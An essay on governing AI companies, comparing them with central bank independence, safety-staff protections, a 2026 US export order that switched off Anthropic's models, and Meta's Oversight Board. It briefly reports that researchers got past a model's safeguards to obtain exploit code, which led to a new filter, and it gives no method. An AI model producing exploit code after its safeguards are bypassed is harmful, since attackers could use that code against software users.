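A new governor can bring high inflation back down. Many people may lose their jobs in the process, as they did under Volcker, but the mistake can be corrected. Barro and Gordon's account of reputation also assumes that the central bank and the public will face the same choice again. If an AI company breaks a promise and this leads to a pandemic, the company's later loss of trust won't undo the deaths.

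Companies can reverse some AI releases more fully than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and the developer loses control of it. The developer also loses control if someone steals the weights.

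This makes the worst leader more important than the average one. If a company has five chief executives in succession, and each has a 10% chance of publishing a model that proves catastrophic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The other four can't undo the damage, however careful they are, whereas good central bank governors can eventually correct most of what a bad one did to prices.

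Lohmann's emergency override therefore needs to change for AI companies. It should be easier to override a decision to publish a model's weights than a decision to keep them private, because the company can still publish later. But waiting can also do lasting damage, for example if a careless rival takes a permanent lead. The case for this imbalance is therefore much weaker for an ordinary product update, which the company can withdraw.

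### Who needs protection from whom?

Central bank law protects the governor because politicians are the ones most tempted to cut interest rates. At an AI company, investors might want to remove a careful chief executive, as shareholders at Danone pressed the board to remove Emmanuel Faber. Or the chief executive might be the one who wants to ignore the safety staff. The two dangers call for nearly opposite rules:

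| Rule | If the chief executive is the guardian of the policy | If the policy must restrain the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | Hard, and only for misconduct | Easy for an independent board |
| Choosing safety staff | The chief executive decides | The board approves each appointment |
| Dismissing safety staff | The chief executive can do it | Only the board can do it, for stated reasons |
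| Votes in the company | Concentrated in the founder's hands | In the hands of people who don't answer to the founder |
| Main danger | Nobody can stop a leader who becomes careless | Investors may win over the board and remove a careful leader |

The same leader can also uphold one safety commitment and weaken another. In February 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to drop its limits on how the department could use Claude. That month Anthropic also weakened its own safety framework. A rule preventing Dario Amodei's dismissal would have protected both decisions.

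The lesson of protecting the leader therefore fails for AI companies, but the lesson of protecting the safety work still applies if the rules also cover the staff who do it. Anthropic's special founder share protects particular people and lapses when too few of them remain. This at least avoids giving the same protection to a successor untested in the job, though founders can change their minds too.

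### Where entrenchment begins

Protection from removal becomes entrenchment when nobody can remove an office-holder who does the job badly. It is hard to tell whether a safety officer is doing badly, because one who blocks every model might be incompetent or might have prevented a disaster, and an unreleased model leaves little evidence either way.

A rule that an officer can be dismissed only for a good reason gives very little protection if the chief executive decides whether there is one. If the officer's colleagues decide, they may protect one another. Directors who own no shares and did not appoint the officer would be more neutral, although they might not understand the technical dispute.

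Term length also matters. A Federal Reserve governor's 14-year term is longer than OpenAI has existed. A three-year term would let a company replace a weak officer without proving misconduct, but an officer hoping for a second term might avoid annoying whoever decides on reappointment. A single, non-renewable term would remove that worry, but the company would also lose good officers when their terms ended.

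Staggered terms also slow down a new leader. OpenAI's chief executive can replace the whole Safety Advisory Group within a year. If the group instead had three members on staggered three-year terms, one seat would open each year, and a new chief executive who chose every replacement could need up to two years to pick a majority. That would give the board time to notice a pattern in the appointments without keeping a poor panel in place for a decade.

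### When the government overrides the lab

A government can also override a lab's judgement, whoever runs the lab. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

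On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department relied partly on a 2018 law about emerging technologies. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. The department had previously advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department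 had exceeded its powers.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and reported that every other model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several weaker Claude models, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it was right, switching off Fable did little to stop attackers, who could use other models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that this made the restriction hard to sustain.

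On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power. These offers are voluntary, but a successor who withdrew them would know that the government had already switched off Anthropic's best models once.

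The order had little of the procedure that protects a central bank governor. The Commerce Department did not publish the order, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds.

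Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Defense Department. The evidence is mixed, since another developer also limited a new model's release at the government's request that month. The rules have not become much clearer since. In August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called voluntary in name only. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

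Within five months, the US government pushed Anthropic first towards fewer limits and then towards more. The main lesson of central bank independence, keeping politicians out, therefore fails for AI labs. A lab fully protected from the government could refuse military uses it thought wrong, but it could also refuse to withdraw a truly dangerous model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable down voluntarily. A more compliant successor might have agreed, and also accepted the Defense Department's terms.

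The lesson about fair procedure does apply to private AI companies. The Supreme Court kept Lisa Cook in office because President Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic asked for something similar. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Giving full notice first could be dangerous if attackers were already using a jailbreak. A short emergency order with a prompt review afterwards would address that danger but would probably need a new law.

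### Independent safety staff inside the lab

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024) proposed protecting a lab's safety staff the way American law protected the heads of independent agencies. The article appeared on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, and used OpenAI as its main example.

Caputo was concerned about the flow of information. The Safety Advisory Group decided which of the Preparedness team's findings to send to managers and the board, and the framework did not protect the group's members from dismissal. So when the board wanted to check the chief executive, it relied on people the chief executive controlled.

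He suggested that the board approve appointments to both bodies, that their members be protected from removal, and that both bodies report directly to the board. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. The Federal Reserve has a similar advantage because it pays its expenses from interest on the government bonds it owns and doesn't have to ask Congress for a budget.

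This proposal suits a lab where the chief executive is the threat, because it protects the people who object without making the chief executive harder to dismiss. It also eases the measurement problem, since staff who run the tests can see a decline that does not show in published figures. But their warnings would not bind anyone. Managers would still decide what to do, subject to the board's veto, and could publish a model's weights before the board met.

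Protection from removal would also not have stopped OpenAI from spreading the Preparedness team's work across other teams in July 2026, because the staff apparently kept their jobs. The protection would have to cover the team's duties and its access to models and the board, as well as its members' jobs.

The separate fund also leaves safety staff with a conflict of interest if they own shares in the company. Suppose a safety researcher earns $400,000 a year from the fund and owns $10 million of the company's shares. A delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost the researcher $500,000, more than a year's pay. To remove the conflict, the lab would have to pay its safety staff without shares, and might then struggle to recruit them.

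Caputo accepted that independent staff would slow a lab down and use resources that could have gone into helpful products, but called these "the costs of regulation". He also argued that the case for independence is stronger in a lab than in government, because an elected president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a lab's pursuit of profit can conflict directly with the public good. This is a persuasive answer to the complaint about delay, but it leaves out rivals that don't slow down. Caputo didn't claim otherwise, and wrote that outside regulation would still be necessary.

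One of his models, the Federal Trade Commission, has since lost its protection in the Supreme Court. That ruling concerns presidential power, so a company can still promise its safety staff job security by contract. But if it broke the contract, a court would probably award them money rather than their old jobs, and a rich company could afford to pay.

### Binding decisions from outside

Meta's Oversight Board tests whether a company can bind itself to an outside body. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should set up similar bodies. Both are members of the board, so they know it well but have a reason to defend it.

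Under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), members serve up to three terms of three years each. Trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions on content. Meta must follow the board's rulings on posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's advice on wider policy is not binding. Changing the charter requires agreement from Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. A new Meta chief executive could not rewrite the charter alone, so it is better protected than any of the leading labs' safety frameworks.

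Yoshino and Lemos want outside bodies for AI to make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would have fixed, staggered terms and secure funding, and companies would have to respond publicly even to advice. They report that Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and that, by the board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of its recommendations in whole or in part. This record is good, but it is weak evidence of how Meta would treat an expensive order, because the count gives minor and major recommendations equal weight.

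Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing and gives its rivals no advantage, while delaying an AI model could cost a lab billions of dollars. Anyone can also read a post, but an outside body judging a model would have to depend on the developer's tests or have the staff and access to run its own.

Speed would be another difficulty. The board has 90 days to decide a standard case, according to Fortune (2021), whereas Anthropic released Fable, withdrew it and restored it within 22 days. The board can hear urgent cases faster, but for AI it would usually have to rule before a release, since no one can recall published weights.

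The body's purpose also matters. Meta's board exists to protect free expression, and in July 2026 it warned that leading AI models might be restricting such expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). A body with that aim might press a lab to loosen safeguards that a biosecurity expert wanted. A board overseeing catastrophic risk would need a different mandate and members.

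Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance and that their board is "far from perfect". But they argue that both fields face the same problem of restraining private companies with great power over the public, and that legislation alone moves too slowly. They are right that features such as published reasons and secure terms would transfer easily. The power to make a company obey a costly order is much harder to transfer, and the board's record on posts can't show that this power would work on an AI company.

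Money may be the board's greatest weakness. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back past payments, but it can stop making new ones. In May 2026 the board's co-chair announced in Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028. The new money was $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, compared with an earlier commitment of at least $30 million a year. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta has been sending the board fewer cases and has told its members it may stop paying after 2028.

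A lab could avoid this by paying for the body in advance. An endowment of $1 billion that earned 3% a year after inflation would provide $30 million a year indefinitely. The endowment would be about a thousandth of the market value of a company like Anthropic. But a body that no longer needed the company's money would be very hard to correct if it became careless, so it would need another check, such as fixed terms for its members or supervision by a court.

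The Oversight Board has also tried to work with other AI companies, though Quartz reports that Meta has not moved forward with the idea. In October 2026 the board appealed directly to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who created the board, was also chief executive when the board's funding was cut. He has run Meta since the board began, so nobody knows how it would fare under a successor.
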